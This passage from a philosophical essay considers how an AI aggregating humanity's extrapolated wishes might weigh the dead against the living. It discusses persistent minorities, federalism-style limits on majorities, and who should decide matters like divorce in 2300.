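But the exception for well-being leaves a gap. A medieval priest might oppose divorce because he believes it makes people miserable. If he still believed this after extrapolation, his wish would count as concern for Anna and Tom, and so would the same wish from billions of others. The AI could close the gap by acting on such wishes only when the people they concern approve. It would then also have to ignore a living mother who wanted it to stop her adult son from ruining his life, unless he approved.

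Some questions, such as how much of the galaxy to leave untouched, also aren't about any particular person. The rule doesn't cover these, so the AI would need another way to combine people's wishes, and the number of dead people would matter again.

### The living as a permanent minority

In a democracy, people who lose a vote can usually hope to win a later one. With equal shares, the living would have much less reason to hope, because the dead would outnumber them in every vote. Political theorists call a group that keeps losing a *persistent minority*. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule can conflict with political equality because numbers are a source of power. Members of a persistent minority can therefore have less power than other people even if every vote counts the same. On this view, federalism and other limits on majorities can be compatible with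 democracy.

This is a respectable reason to protect the living, since it would apply to any group in their position. But it doesn't support leaving out the dead, which would give them no power at all. It also raises the question of which other minorities need protection. A small people whose last member died in 1800 would be outvoted just as reliably by the rest of the dead, and a rule protecting the living wouldn't help them.

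Federalism protects regional minorities by letting them run their own affairs. The same approach would let the living decide about marriage, because they are the ones who marry, and leave the dead some control over their graves and reputations. Cederborg's rule would have a similar result. The approach also fits Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle, since people usually have the most at stake in their own affairs.

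But hardly anyone alive today will be married in 2300, unless the AI greatly extends people's lives. If the people who have to live under a rule should decide it, then the decision about divorce belongs to the people of 2300, and most of them aren't in either group.
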